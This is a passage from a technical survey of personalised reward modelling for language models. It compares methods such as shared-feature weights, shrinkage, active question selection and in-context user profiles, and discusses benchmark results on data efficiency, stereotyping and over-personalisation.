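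Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between a model's training error and its error on the whole population. According to the bound, adding raters matters more than adding comparisons per rater. Even with unlimited comparisons from a fixed group of raters, the gap doesn't vanish, because the group may still be unrepresentative. By their formula, the best design is one comparison from each of as many people as possible. That can't be right for learning personal features, since a single choice per person doesn't show whether people disagree with each other or are just inconsistent in their own choices. The bound covers only the gap between the two errors, and a small gap doesn't show that the model has learned anything personal.

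### When people do not fit the shared part

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, drop the assumption that the shared features fit every user. They give each user a low-rank adapter but share one of its two thin matrices among all users. In the 4,096-by-4,096 example, this halves the parameters specific to each user, from 65,536 to 32,768. That is far fewer than full fine-tuning needs, but still thousands of times more than eight feature weights.

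Their bound on an individual's loss contains two terms that more comparisons don't reduce. The first measures the squared distance between that person's true parameters and the best approximation the shared part allows. The second measures how much of the whole population's variation the shared part misses.

The experiment offers only weak support. On Reddit TLDR, the method reached 74.65% accuracy with one language model and 66.93% with another, beating the best competing methods by 1.4 and 0.8 percentage points. The experiment used only the five most prolific annotators, who mostly agree with the majority.

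Published results conflict on whether personalisation helps, with global models sometimes matching or beating personalised ones. Kang (2026) addresses this conflict in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* and proves that fast learning is possible if and only if users' weights cover the directions in feature space that could change which response is best. With that coverage, the total reward lost to wrong recommendations stays bounded however long the system runs, but without it the loss grows with the logarithm of time for at least some possible populations. The proof assumes weighted-sum rewards, a fixed finite set of users and a clear gap between each user's best response and the next best. Near-ties, which are common in PRISM, have no such gap. Kang's main simulation had ten users and ran for 400,000 rounds, so its early learning phase could be far longer than Hanne's entire history.

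Kang's claim that diversity among users helps differs mostly in wording from Liu and colleagues' claim that similarity does. Both results improve when users vary substantially along each of the k shared directions, and Liu and colleagues' result also improves when users vary little in any other direction. A population can therefore be too uniform to reveal the features or too varied for k features to describe.

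### Pulling a user towards the average

Even eight weights are hard to estimate from ten noisy clicks. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which combines an estimate from the user's own data with the population average and relies more on that data as it accumulates.

Take a single feature. Suppose people's true weights on it vary around the average with a variance of 0.25, so a typical person is about 0.5 away from the average. Suppose also that the variance of an estimate from n comparisons is 4/n. The 4 is the Bradley–Terry value when the feature differs by 1 in every pair and the choices are close to coin tosses. The best weight to put on the user's own estimate is then

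0.25 / (0.25 + 4/n)

| Comparisons | Weight on the user's own data | Expected squared error, own data only | Expected squared error, population average only | Expected squared error, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

At ten comparisons, ignoring Hanne's clicks altogether is more accurate on average than relying on them alone. Combining the two is better than either.

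Hanne's clicks on their own gave a weight of 1.39 for brevity and 2.20 for opening with the answer. Suppose the population averages are −0.2 and 0.5, because most people like somewhat longer answers and most like to see the answer first. Shrinkage reduces Hanne's weights to 0.41 and 1.15. Her real preference, for seeing the answer first, had 1.6 times the weight of the spurious one for brevity, and now has 2.8 times the weight. Lopsided choices like hers give less precise estimates than 4/n implies, so her weights should be pulled even further towards the average.

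A developer has to estimate the between-user variance from other users' data. Suppose each user's estimate is based on ten comparisons, and these estimates have a variance of 0.65 across users. If label noise accounts for 0.40 of that, the remaining 0.25 is real difference between users. The developer will fit noise if the estimate of between-user variance is too high, and will give everybody the global model if it is too low.

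Eldagla and colleagues build shrinkage into the factorised model by splitting each user's weights into a population part and a personal deviation, and penalising large deviations. The penalty is equivalent to assuming that deviations follow a normal distribution around zero. On a dataset with a median of 225 comparisons per user, their model scored 73% on its training pairs and 67% on held-out pairs, while LoRe scored 99.5% and 61%. Almost all of the model's advantage on held-out pairs came from the population part. For new users, adding a personal deviation fitted to five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, and adding one fitted to up to 50 comparisons never beat using the population part alone.

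The simplest explanation is that users vary little along these features, so the right amount of shrinkage is close to total. Too strong a penalty doesn't explain the result, because removing it didn't help existing users either. The method can also detect a clear preference, since accuracy rose from 54% to 83% when the researchers planted an artificial one in the PRISM data.

Other methods use uncertainty in similar ways. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reduces the influence of a VPL-style user vector when the signal in the comparisons is unclear. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) compute a probability distribution over a user's weights and use its average. In simulations, their 90% intervals contained the true value about 89% of the time with either 10 or 25 comparisons. The simulated users followed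 the method's own assumptions, so this confirms that the calculation works but not that the intervals would be as accurate for real people.

### What sharing gets wrong

If no shared feature captures what a user cares about, the fit will use the combination of features that best matches their choices. Suppose Hanne wants the answer first, but f includes brevity and not the answer's position. If the answer-first response is also the shorter one in 80% of pairs, and 20% of her labels are wrong, brevity matches 68% of her choices in the long run. The fitted weight on brevity then approaches ln(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75. More labels make this estimate more precise, even though she has no preference for brevity. Shrinkage doesn't fix this, because its effect fades as data accumulate.

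Because PAL's weights must add up to one, it also can't represent a new user who lies outside the range spanned by its prototypes, a limit Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If one prototype represents a preference for 50-word answers and the other for 300-word answers, a user who wants 20 words will get 50.

A possible remedy is to add to the shared part a personal correction in which only a few numbers can differ from zero. In *Sample-Efficient Personalization*, Pal, Varshney and colleagues (2022) prove that this method can recover both parts, but the number of comparisons needed per user grows with the cube of the number of shared dimensions, so eight dimensions would give 512, before constants. The proof also assumes numerical ratings and normally distributed inputs, so it does not cover learning from ten binary clicks.

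Faults in the shared features are harder to escape, because every user inherits them. Training could have built the formatting bug in LoRe's code into f for the whole population, for example. If a feature captures only the fault, a new user's data can in principle push that feature's weight to zero. But learned features usually mix several properties, so a user who likes the useful part of a feature gets the fault along with it. Because f is frozen, she cannot separate the two however much feedback she gives.

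Barreto and colleagues note that developers can add hand-written features to the learned ones. Adding length as a feature would give it an explicit weight that a developer can inspect or set to zero, although the learned features may still partly encode length.

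## Deciding how many comparisons to collect, and which

Fitting eight weights per user takes less data than fitting thousands, but the number of weights doesn't show how much a user's comparisons will improve predictions. Learning curves measure this by plotting accuracy for new users against the number of comparisons each has given. So far, accuracy has improved a lot for simulated users and only a little for real ones.

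### What the comparisons buy

The table gives ranking accuracy for new users, whose data was not used to train the shared features. All the reward models build on Skywork-Reward, a public 8-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3.1. The global model is a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to data from all the training users.

| Comparisons per new user | Dataset | Users | Source | Global model | Personalised model | Gain in points |
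|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 conversations | PRISM | Real | Cai and colleagues | 64.2% | 64.9% | 0.7 |
| 9 | PersonalLLM | Simulated | Xu and colleagues | 89.0% | 95.5% | 6.5 |
| 10 | HelpSteer2 | Simulated | Xu and colleagues | 63.2% | 71.2% | 8.0 |
| 12 | Chatbot Arena | Real | Xu and colleagues | 78.1% | 81.0% | 2.9 |
| 50 | Reddit TLDR | Real | Cai and colleagues | 67.8% | 69.0% | 1.2 |
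| 50 | Reddit TLDR | Real | Xu and colleagues | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |

The last two rows use the same dataset and the same number of comparisons, but the gains differ by a factor of almost five, mostly because the global models differ. The global model that Xu and colleagues trained did slightly worse than Skywork-Reward with no extra training, which scored 64.6%, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.8 points between runs. Their personalised model would be only about 2.3 points ahead of the stronger global model in the row above. On HelpSteer2, their global model was also weaker than the untrained Skywork-Reward, which scored 67.4%. Using Skywork-Reward as the baseline there cuts the gain from 8.0 points to 3.8.

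The Chatbot Arena result is the best evidence from open-ended chat, but it comes from only 38 active users with about 15 test comparisons each. Each run treated half of them as new users, so a gain of 2.9 points amounts to about eight comparisons. The five runs also reshuffled the same 38 people, so the variation between runs doesn't show how much the result would change with different people.

Collecting more comparisons per user made little difference on Reddit TLDR. When Cai and colleagues raised the number per training user from 100 to 150, their personalised model's accuracy for those users rose from 68.7% to 69.0%, and the global model's rose from 67.8% to 68.1%. The gain from personalisation was 0.9 points in both cases.

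Results improve faster with more comparisons when the users are simulated. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces PReF, which also models a user's reward as a weighted sum of shared features. Language models simulated 84 users, each with two traits, such as a preference for long answers. With a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), responses chosen for a new user beat the original responses 77% of the time after five comparisons, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty. With fewer than ten comparisons, PReF was 10–15% better than a global model at telling preferred responses from rejected ones. The paper also reports a win rate of 80% after ten comparisons on PRISM, but language models supplied most of those labels, so this result isn't evidence about PRISM's real participants.

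*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) fits 20 weights per user. GPT-4o proposes the features, such as how humorous a response is, and a small language model scores each response on them. GPT-4o also simulated the users. In one experiment, eight simulated users each chose one of four explanations of each topic. With Phi-4-Mini as the scoring model, accuracy was 75.3% after 50 questions, against 25% for guessing, and remained high with as few as 16. A conventional reward model trained separately for each user reached 72.0% at best. It fitted its training questions almost perfectly, which is a sign of overfitting. The experiment did not include a global model for comparison. Its 16 questions also give more information than 16 pairwise comparisons, because users chose from four responses instead of two.

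### With thousands of comparisons per user

Dong and colleagues started from LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 language model, and compared eight personalisation methods on users with plenty of data. The users were five real annotators from Reddit TLDR, six simulated personas with opposed tastes from P-SOUPS, and eight public reward models standing in for people in PersonalLLM.

A separate reward model for each user was a strong baseline, second only to a shared model that takes a learned vector for each user as an extra input. Learning from other users in this way improved accuracy by up to 6%. Where users strongly disagreed, the gap between methods reached 36%. On the five real annotators, all methods but one did about equally well, which fits the high agreement among those people. The exception put three past choices into the language model's prompt and was close to guessing.

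The researchers also tested new PersonalLLM users with 30, 100 and 300 comparisons. The best method was group preference optimisation (GPO), which trains a small network on many users to predict a person's next choice from their earlier ones. Within that range, it performed almost as well as separate models trained on each user's full data. Giving a new user the reward model of the most similar existing user barely improved on the global model, perhaps because there were so few existing users to choose from.

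Personalisation can also make a reward model worse at judging safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues took a model that was already good at both, fine-tuned it on individual users, and ran it on RewardBench, a public test of whether reward models rank correct and safe responses first. Performance on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20% after training on the simulated users, but hardly changed after training on the real annotators. The study fine-tuned whole models, which can overwrite existing abilities. Fitting eight weights on frozen features can't do that, although the weights can still favour features associated with unsafe responses.

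### Learning a better starting point

Cai and colleagues try to get more out of each comparison. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), uses the factorised reward with only two shared features and learns starting weights w₀ that are easy to adapt. Training repeats two steps:

1. For each user in a small batch, start from w₀ and take one step that improves the fit to a tenth of that user's comparisons. This gives w_u = w₀ − α∇L_u(w₀), where L_u is the Bradley–Terry loss and α the step size.
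2. Measure the loss of w_u on the user's other comparisons, then change w₀ and the features to reduce it.

The starting point, w₀, is therefore good if it works well after one step, even if it is not the best average. Training also counts users more heavily when their loss remains high. A new user's weights start at w₀ and are updated with the same kind of step.

On PRISM, this gave 64.9% accuracy for new users, compared with 63.1% when each user's weights were trained independently and 64.2% for the global model. Independent training was 1.1 points less accurate than the global model, so most of the 1.8-point improvement over independent training only recovers that loss. The paper's headline results are slightly higher because they use a newer version of Skywork-Reward than most of the competing methods do.

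Much of MRM's remaining gain may come from a better shared model rather than from personalisation. The paper reports using the Adam optimiser with a step size of 0.001 on PRISM. Adam's first step moves each weight by about the step size, however strong the evidence, so a single step would change Hanne's two weights by about 0.001 each. Unless the features have very large values, her reward model would be almost identical to everyone else's. Xu and colleagues' results on simulated HelpSteer2 users are consistent with this: increasing the number of comparisons per new user from 10 to 50 left MRM's accuracy at 64.7%.

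A developer can check whether the fitted weights capture differences between users by giving each user somebody else's weights. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* describes such a test with PAL, VPL, PReF, LoRe and GPO, using preference labels from up to eight past interactions per user. Each method picked one of 64 responses, which was scored on its word overlap with text the user had written. Scores ranged from about 0.15 to 0.27, and swapping weights changed them by at most 0.0008. The prompt that produced the 64 responses included the user's profile, which may have left little to personalise. But if swapping makes no difference in the developer's own system, collecting more comparisons for the same model is unlikely to help.

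### Turning unlabelled responses into labels

PerSPL, the method of Xu and colleagues, tries to supplement a user's comparisons with responses that nobody has judged. It works in four steps:

1. Fit a reward model to the real comparisons, with a penalty that pulls the average score of each pair towards zero. This makes scores comparable across prompts.
2. For each user, fit a rising curve that converts a score into the probability that a response with that score is one the user chose.
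3. Score a shared pool of unlabelled responses. Label a response as liked if its probability is above a threshold such as 80%, label it as disliked if it is below 20%, and discard the rest.
4. Train a fresh reward model on the real comparisons and these pseudo-labels, then repeat.

The penalty is essential. In four tests on HelpSteer2 and Reddit TLDR, pseudo-labels lowered accuracy for training users by 2.9 to 6.5 points without the penalty and raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with it. For new users, who have the least data, the increase was only 0.0 to 0.6 points, and three of the four confidence intervals included zero.

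They could also entrench a mistake. Suppose the first model learns from Hanne's ten clicks to favour short answers. Her curve is based on only 20 scored responses. If she picked all five of the highest-scoring ones, any response that scores at least as high as they do gets a probability of 100%. Very short replies in the pool then become confident examples of what she likes, and long replies that open with the answer become examples of what she dislikes. The next model is trained on hundreds of labels that all favour brevity, although Hanne has provided no new information. The confidence threshold doesn't help, because the confidence comes from the mistaken model.

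PerSPL has some protection against this because the real comparisons keep 60–80% of the weight in training, and only they determine the curve. But those comparisons contain the coincidence that misled the first model. When Xu and colleagues flipped 20% of labels at random, pseudo-labels raised accuracy on PersonalLLM from 81.5% to 84.7%. Random errors partly cancel out, though, whereas a spurious feature pushes every pseudo-label in the same direction. It would be sensible to have the user compare a few of the confidently labelled responses before training on the rest.

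### Choosing the questions

PReF has a rule for finding pairs that separate explanations the existing data cannot. For a pair of responses whose features differ by x, it calculates

uncertainty = √(xᵀ H⁻¹ x), where H = βI + Σ p(1 − p) x xᵀ

The sum runs over the comparisons so far, p is the predicted probability of the user's choice in each, I is the identity matrix and β is the strength of the penalty on large weights. The result is roughly the standard deviation of the predicted difference in reward. PReF has the user compare the pair with the largest value.

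Suppose there are two features, length and concreteness, and a user has compared eight pairs in which one response was both longer and more concrete. Each difference is x = (1, 1). Let β be 1 and p be close to one half, so that each comparison adds a quarter of x xᵀ to H. The variances of the estimates are then:

| Comparisons | Sum of the two weights | Difference between the weights | Weight on length |
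|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 pairs where both features agree | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| 9 pairs where both agree | 0.36 | 2.00 | 0.59 |
| Unlimited pairs where both agree | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 8 pairs where both agree, 1 where they conflict | 0.40 | 1.33 | 0.43 |

After the first eight pairs, the uncertainty is √0.40 = 0.63 for another pair of the same kind and √2 = 1.41 for a pair with a long, vague answer and a short, concrete one, so the rule picks the second pair. That one comparison reduces the uncertainty about length by more than any number of further pairs in which the features agree. The calculation also overstates the value of those further pairs. As the model's prediction that the user will pick the long, concrete answer becomes more confident, p moves away from one half and each new pair adds less.

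PReF finds the most uncertain direction among its features and generates two responses at opposite ends of it, rather than searching for a suitable pair. In simulation, Shenfeld and colleagues found that 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

The rule covers only features the reward model has. If none of them represents concreteness, the rule won't favour pairs that separate length from concreteness. It also assumes that people answer unusual pairs as reliably as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. A user may find both a long, vague answer and a short, concrete one unappealing, and may choose at random if they have no real preference.

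Shenfeld and colleagues also tried PReF on 28 volunteers. After 15 comparisons each, the volunteers preferred personalised versions of GPT-4o's responses to the originals 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). That interval is about twice as wide as 420 independent choices would give, which suggests that the method worked much better for some volunteers than for others. The study included no responses optimised for the average person, so some of the 67% could reflect changes that almost everyone would like.

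FaST is simpler and gives everyone the same questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions. The questions cannot adapt to a user's earlier answers, but the developer can check in advance that length, tone and concreteness vary separately. Sharing the questions also makes users' answers directly comparable. For a new product, a short fixed questionnaire is probably a better start than adaptive selection, which depends on already having good features.

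*T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collects comparisons while the chatbot is in use. For each question, the chatbot writes two responses using reward-guided decoding. One follows the current estimate of the user's taste, and the other gets a bonus for words whose reward the model is uncertain about. The user picks one, and the reward model updates before the next question. The bonus raised the score by 0.13, compared with 0.06 for a method that explores more randomly. With GPT-4o playing a user who wants concise answers, scores on three language models rose steeply for 20 rounds, peaked between 40 and 60, and then levelled off or fell slightly. The researchers suggest that overfitting caused the fall.

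Their noise test casts doubt on what those scores measure. With correct feedback, the final score was 0.656, compared with 0.451 for an untrained reward model. When they reversed about half of the answers, so that the feedback contained almost no information, the score was still 0.610. About three quarters of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the answers being right. The score was 0.493 even when they reversed 90% of the answers, which should have taught the system to be wordy. The curve's shape may be weak evidence of how quickly the system learns a person's taste.

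*Bridging Exploration and Persona* (2026) presents a system that compares candidate descriptions of the user in pairs, drawing them from a fixed set based on the user's history. Finding the best candidate takes less data than estimating many weights, but the system can't recover if none of the candidates is right.

### How many to ask for

With fewer than ten comparisons, it is best to keep the shared model and use the comparisons to adjust one or two weights, or to choose between a few prototype users. Evidence from real people supports this caution. The gain on PRISM was 0.7 points, and Eldagla and colleagues found that a personal correction fitted to five comparisons made predictions worse. PReF improved rapidly with five answers, but its users were simulated. The advice to use these few comparisons on pairs where features conflict is based on the arithmetic above, and applying it to real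 users with so few comparisons is an extrapolation.

With 10 to 50 comparisons from a user, it is reasonable to fit a handful of weights with strong shrinkage. Results from real people (Chatbot Arena users, PReF volunteers and Reddit annotators) suggest a small average benefit. A target of 15 to 20 well-chosen questions is extrapolated from simulations. The developer should judge the benefit across many users, because accuracy measured on 20 held-out comparisons from one person has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

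The only real evidence here on collecting more than about 100 comparisons comes from Reddit TLDR, where going from 100 to 150 per training user added 0.3 points. Those annotators learned a common standard for summaries, so people choosing by personal taste might gain more from the extra data, though this is a guess. Additional comparisons seem better used to cover new subjects and separate features than to repeat the same kind of pair.

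A separate reward model for each user is plausible only with thousands of comparisons from that user. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2022 that reward models learned very little from fewer than about 2,000. Even with enough data, Dong and colleagues found clear benefits only for simulated users who disagreed strongly, and little or no benefit for five real annotators. Anyone who trains such models should compare their safety and reasoning scores with those of the original model before using them.

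## Asking a language model to infer preferences from the history

Fitting weights only works if the features represent what the user cares about. In-context personalisation doesn't have this limit, because a language model reads the comparisons as text. It may work out from Hanne's ten comparisons that she wants the answer first, even if no developer thought of that feature. The model then either writes responses for her or acts as a judge, predicting which of two candidate responses she would prefer.

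### Raw examples and written profiles

The simplest version puts past comparisons into the prompt unchanged. In *EpiPersona* (2026), for instance, the judge is given earlier conversations with both responses and the user's choice, and must predict which of two new responses the user will pick. This helps a little. In *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), adding the user's history raised the accuracy of a Llama 3.1 8B judge from 56.4% to 58.5% on Chatbot Arena and from 52.0% to 56.2% on PRISM. Guessing would give 50%, but the test is unusually hard because it comes from *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, which kept only comparisons on which five language-model judges disagreed.

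The SynthesizeMe method adds a written profile of the user:

1. The language model sees a past question with its two responses, explains which one the user might prefer, and predicts the choice. Explanations that lead to a wrong prediction are thrown out.
2. After ten attempts on random subsets of the user's comparisons, the method keeps the set of explanations that best predicts the user's other comparisons.
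3. The language model writes a short profile based on those explanations.
4. With the profile in the prompt, ten more attempts select the past comparisons that work best as examples.

The profile and the examples then go into the judge's prompt. Users typically had 5 to 15 comparisons. With Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy rose from 56.7% to 62.0% on Chatbot Arena and from 54.4% to 57.0% on PRISM. Most of the gain seems to come from the examples. The examples alone gave 62.0% and 57.8%, while the profile alone gave 53.7% and 53.8%, slightly worse than no personalisation. An 8B model benefited from the profile on Chatbot Arena, though the margin of error there is about four points.

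Accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose by about 0.8 points with each extra comparison as the number of comparisons per user increased from 2 to 15. Part of that rise could come from a change in which users were tested, since the results for larger numbers of comparisons include only users who had made enough of them.

The clear advantage of a profile over a list of weights is that Hanne can read and correct it. But she may not catch every mistake. Most people in Wu's experiment defended a response they had rejected, so some would probably accept a plausible but wrong description of themselves.

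### Training a model to use histories

P-GenRM trains the judge to turn a user's history into a scoring scheme. The judge reads the new question and a random sample of the user's past comparisons, describes what the user probably wants here, derives weighted criteria, and scores each response. It first learns by imitating a filtered set of evaluations by OpenAI's o3. Reinforcement learning then gives it one point for scoring the user's chosen response higher, and up to half a point for covering preferences that the user stated or the researchers generated. The last stage trains it on harder pairs.

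The median user in this benchmark has 7 comparisons on Chatbot Arena and 22 on PRISM. The 8B version of P-GenRM reached 72.7% and 65.3% on the two datasets. Averaging 16 evaluations based on the user's own history with 8 based on similar users' histories raised this to 75.9% and 68.1%. Using only the 8 evaluations based on similar users' histories gave 66.9% and 57.7%, so those histories are a poor substitute for the user's own.

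It is less clear how much of the improvement over the raw-history prompt comes from personalisation, since a global reward model trained on the same datasets reached 67.2% and 63.3%. Replacing each user's history with another user's, as in the swap test for fitted weights, would help settle this.

*PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a single text written by the user. Its judge reasons about which of two responses better matches that text's style. In training, the correct response was another text by the same author or a lightly reworded one, and the wrong response came from a different author or a language model. With one sample, the 7B judge chose correctly about 94% of the time, up from about 77% before training. Two more samples raised accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

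This is weak evidence about preferences. The test measures authorship, its main test set covers only five authors, and Hanne may not want answers that read like her own emails. Llama 3.1 70B did about as well with no special training.

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trains the model that writes the responses. Each training example contains a few comparisons from one simulated user, followed by a new comparison from the same user. Training makes the model more likely to write the response this user prefers and less likely to write the other, given the earlier comparisons. After training on many simulated users, the model should be able to adapt to a new user from the prompt alone. In an extended version, it writes a description of the user before the response.

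One test used simulated users who wanted positive or negative, short or long reviews of films and books. With four comparisons in the prompt, FSPO's reviews beat those of the original Llama 3.2 3B 78% of the time. With eight, they won 80% of the time, or 92% if the model described the user first. The original model won 69% of the time when it saw the same eight comparisons without FSPO training. FSPO's win rates were about seven percentage points lower for users whose tastes fell between those in the training data.

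The researchers also had 50 people label some comparisons and then judge responses to 11 new questions. The participants preferred FSPO's responses to the original model's 68% of the time. Some of that preference may reflect a general improvement rather than personalisation. In the simulated version of this task, a model given ordinary preference training and no user history beat the original model 72% of the time, compared with 83% for FSPO. The human study didn't include such a model.

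### Why no training does not mean no overfitting

A language model can overfit to Hanne's ten clicks even though in-context personalisation fits no parameters to her. The clicks contain the same coincidences whether an optimiser or a language model processes them.

Singh and colleagues point out that N comparisons with perfect labels can distinguish at most 2^N kinds of user, or 1,024 for ten comparisons. If one label in five is wrong, each comparison provides at most 0.28 bits of information. Ten comparisons then provide at most 2.8 bits, enough to distinguish about seven equally common kinds of user. A profile that describes Hanne as a practical person who likes short, friendly answers and dislikes jargon makes more claims than 2.8 bits can support. The rest has to come from the language model's prior, the assumptions about people in general that it learned in training.

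The prior can also outweigh the evidence. A preference for the answer first explains one more of Hanne's ten clicks than a preference for brevity does. At an error rate of 20%, that extra match multiplies the odds in its favour by four. But "prefers concise answers" is a much more common description of a user than "wants the answer first and the explanation after it". If the prior makes brevity five times as probable, the odds after ten clicks are still 5 to 4 in favour of brevity. After twenty clicks in the same proportions, they are 16 to 5 in favour of answer-first, the correct preference.

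This resembles shrinkage towards a population average, except that the average and the strength of the shrinkage come from the language model's training, and the developer hasn't estimated either from real users.

Trying several profiles and keeping the best is another source of overfitting. If SynthesizeMe checks ten profiles against three of a user's comparisons, a profile that predicts no better than chance has a one in eight chance of getting all three right, and the chance that at least one of ten such profiles does so is about 74%. With five comparisons, it is 27%, and with ten it is 1%. Real profiles overlap, so these figures are somewhat too high, but a perfect score on three comparisons is still weak evidence that a profile is accurate.

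Inferred profiles tend to be generic. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot, and SynthesizeMe used GPT-4o-mini to check whether each profile strongly matched its user's statement. With the 70B model, 56% of profiles did, but about 47% also matched a randomly chosen user's statement, so most of the apparent accuracy comes from descriptions that fit many people.

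A model can also make errors by stereotyping users, and training can teach it to do so. FSPO's simulated users start from an age, a gender and a location, and a language model decides what such a person would prefer. To illustrate why varied responses are useful, the paper suggests that a cooking video would suit a younger, tech-savvy person, while a recipe book or a class might suit an older one. A model trained on such data may learn another language model's stereotypes of older people. If Hanne's history mentions that she is retired, the model may recommend the recipe book even if videos work well for her.

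Demographic details don't seem to improve predictions much. Zhang and colleagues gave o3 several kinds of information about PRISM users. Accuracy was 62.4% with no such information, 63.3% with demographics, 64.0% with a profile inferred from the history, and 64.2% with the user's statement of how the chatbot should respond. The differences are small and the test used only 15% of the data. Still, asking people what they want looks at least as good as inferring it, and takes less effort. Accuracy was 66.2% when o3 had the inferred profile, the user's statement, and the user's ratings of how much qualities such as factuality and creativity matter.

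Stereotypes can also limit the options a user sees. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, combined 50 invented personas with 100 requests for advice. They checked whether the responses left out options useful to the persona, and whether the omissions correlated with traits such as gender, age or economic status. Across 13 language models, adding user profiles and memories worsened scores for this kind of narrowing by an average of 41.7%.

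When a model has no history for a user, guessing their preferences can be worse than not personalising. Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, tested 21 language models on simulated users with hidden preferences and let the models ask up to five questions before answering. The models asked 1.4 on average. In 29.0% of cases, the personalised response fitted the user less well than a generic one.

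### Finding the preference that belongs to the context

All ten of Hanne's comparisons are about gardening. A language model that infers from them that she "wants the answer first" may apply that rule to every request, including one for help with a condolence letter, even though her history can't show whether she wants it outside gardening.

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can match preferences to contexts. The benchmark has 756 histories of simulated users, each with eight past conversations and a new request. The preferences depend on a person, place, tool or activity in the user's life. For example, one researcher wants classical methods emphasised in a paper with Dr Chen and computational methods in a paper with Dr Park. Users reveal these preferences only through feedback, and the model has to infer which one applies to the new request.

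F1 combines precision (how much of the inferred preference is correct) and recall (how much of the true preference it covers) into one score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest F1 of the ten models, at 56%, with 49% precision and 65% recall. Giving the models only the past conversations that shared the current preference raised F1 by 18 to 30 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 76%. Even then, every model's precision stayed below 70%, so the inferred preferences still included details that weren't part of the true preference.

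Kim and colleagues examined 50 poor answers from each of two models:

| Error | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Used a preference from the wrong context | 86% | 40% |
| Relied on the request or common sense and ignored the history | 10% | 50% |
| Too vague | 2% | 6% |
| No clear basis in the conversations | 2% | 4% |

The reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, relied more on the history, but often on the wrong part of it. Outright invention was rare, which makes these errors hard to spot, since a developer who checks the profile against the history will usually find a real conversation behind the mistake.

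The models did best when a user's preference had changed over time, even though this should have been the harder case. This is probably because they relied heavily on recent conversations, and the current preference tends to appear near the end of those histories. The same reliance would give worse results for a user who returns to an old topic. Summarising each conversation first raised the weakest model's score by 13 points but slightly lowered the reasoning models' scores.

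CUPID's users are simulated, and the benchmark deliberately uses preferences that nobody could guess from common sense, so its scores don't show how often models would get real users' preferences wrong. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well score higher. But newer models still have trouble with the simpler task of deciding whether to use a preference they already know.

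### Knowing when to leave a preference out

In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave language models a stored profile of a user and had them write on the user's behalf to someone such as a tax agent or a loan officer. Each profile contained five preferences, including ones for humour, emojis or a nickname. Human annotators marked which preferences suited each task, and the researchers kept only clear-cut cases.

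All ten models could recall every preference when asked, yet they applied between 38% and 86% of the unsuitable ones. One response began a bank loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!", and another signed a message to an insurance agent as "Rambo". Mistral 7B misapplied the fewest preferences, but it also applied only half of the suitable ones. Turning on step-by-step reasoning increased the use of both suitable and unsuitable preferences.

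An instruction to use only suitable preferences helped a great deal:

| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied: default prompt | Unsuitable preferences applied: selective prompt | Suitable preferences applied: default prompt | Suitable preferences applied: selective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 12.8% | 88.7% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 40.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 53.0% | 14.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% |
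| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 21.5% | 87.3% | 86.6% |

Yoon and colleagues stress that the instruction doesn't solve the problem, and I agree, because 13% is still a high rate for mistakes such as putting jokes in official letters. But the instruction adds just one paragraph to the prompt and reduces suitable personalisation by less than four points, so a developer should try it before anything more complicated.

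In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) looked for where the process goes wrong. When they asked Gemma 4 31B only whether each BenchPreS preference applied, it correctly rejected 99% of the unsuitable ones. When they asked it to write the response, the same preferences showed strongly in the text, scoring an average of 9.4 on a scale from 1 to 10. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could still tell suitable from unsuitable preferences while the models were answering, so the information had not been lost.

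The researchers then had each model label the preferences and write the response in a single output. For most models and datasets, the response more often followed a wrong label than ignored a right one. The labels were also often worse than when labelling was the only task. Ministral 3 8B, the smallest model, rejected 84% of unsuitable BenchPreS preferences when it only labelled them, but 19% when it also wrote the response. Mentioning in the prompt that an answer would be needed was enough to shift the model's scores towards "apply", though it still ranked suitable preferences above unsuitable ones nearly as well as before.

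Because the shift is fairly uniform, subtracting a constant from the score for "apply" reduced the unwanted preferences and kept most of the wanted ones. This requires access to the model's output probabilities. A developer without that access could try using two calls, one to decide which preferences apply and another to write the response given only those preferences. The results suggest that this would help, although the second call could not correct a mistake made in the first.

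### Whether people want their memories used

Outsiders can say which preferences don't belong in clear-cut cases, such as a letter to a tax agent, but only the user can judge in an ordinary chat. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 participants compared responses written with and without their stored memories. When the prompt told the chatbot to use memories where appropriate, participants preferred the response with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9% of the time. They rated the two about the same in the remaining cases.

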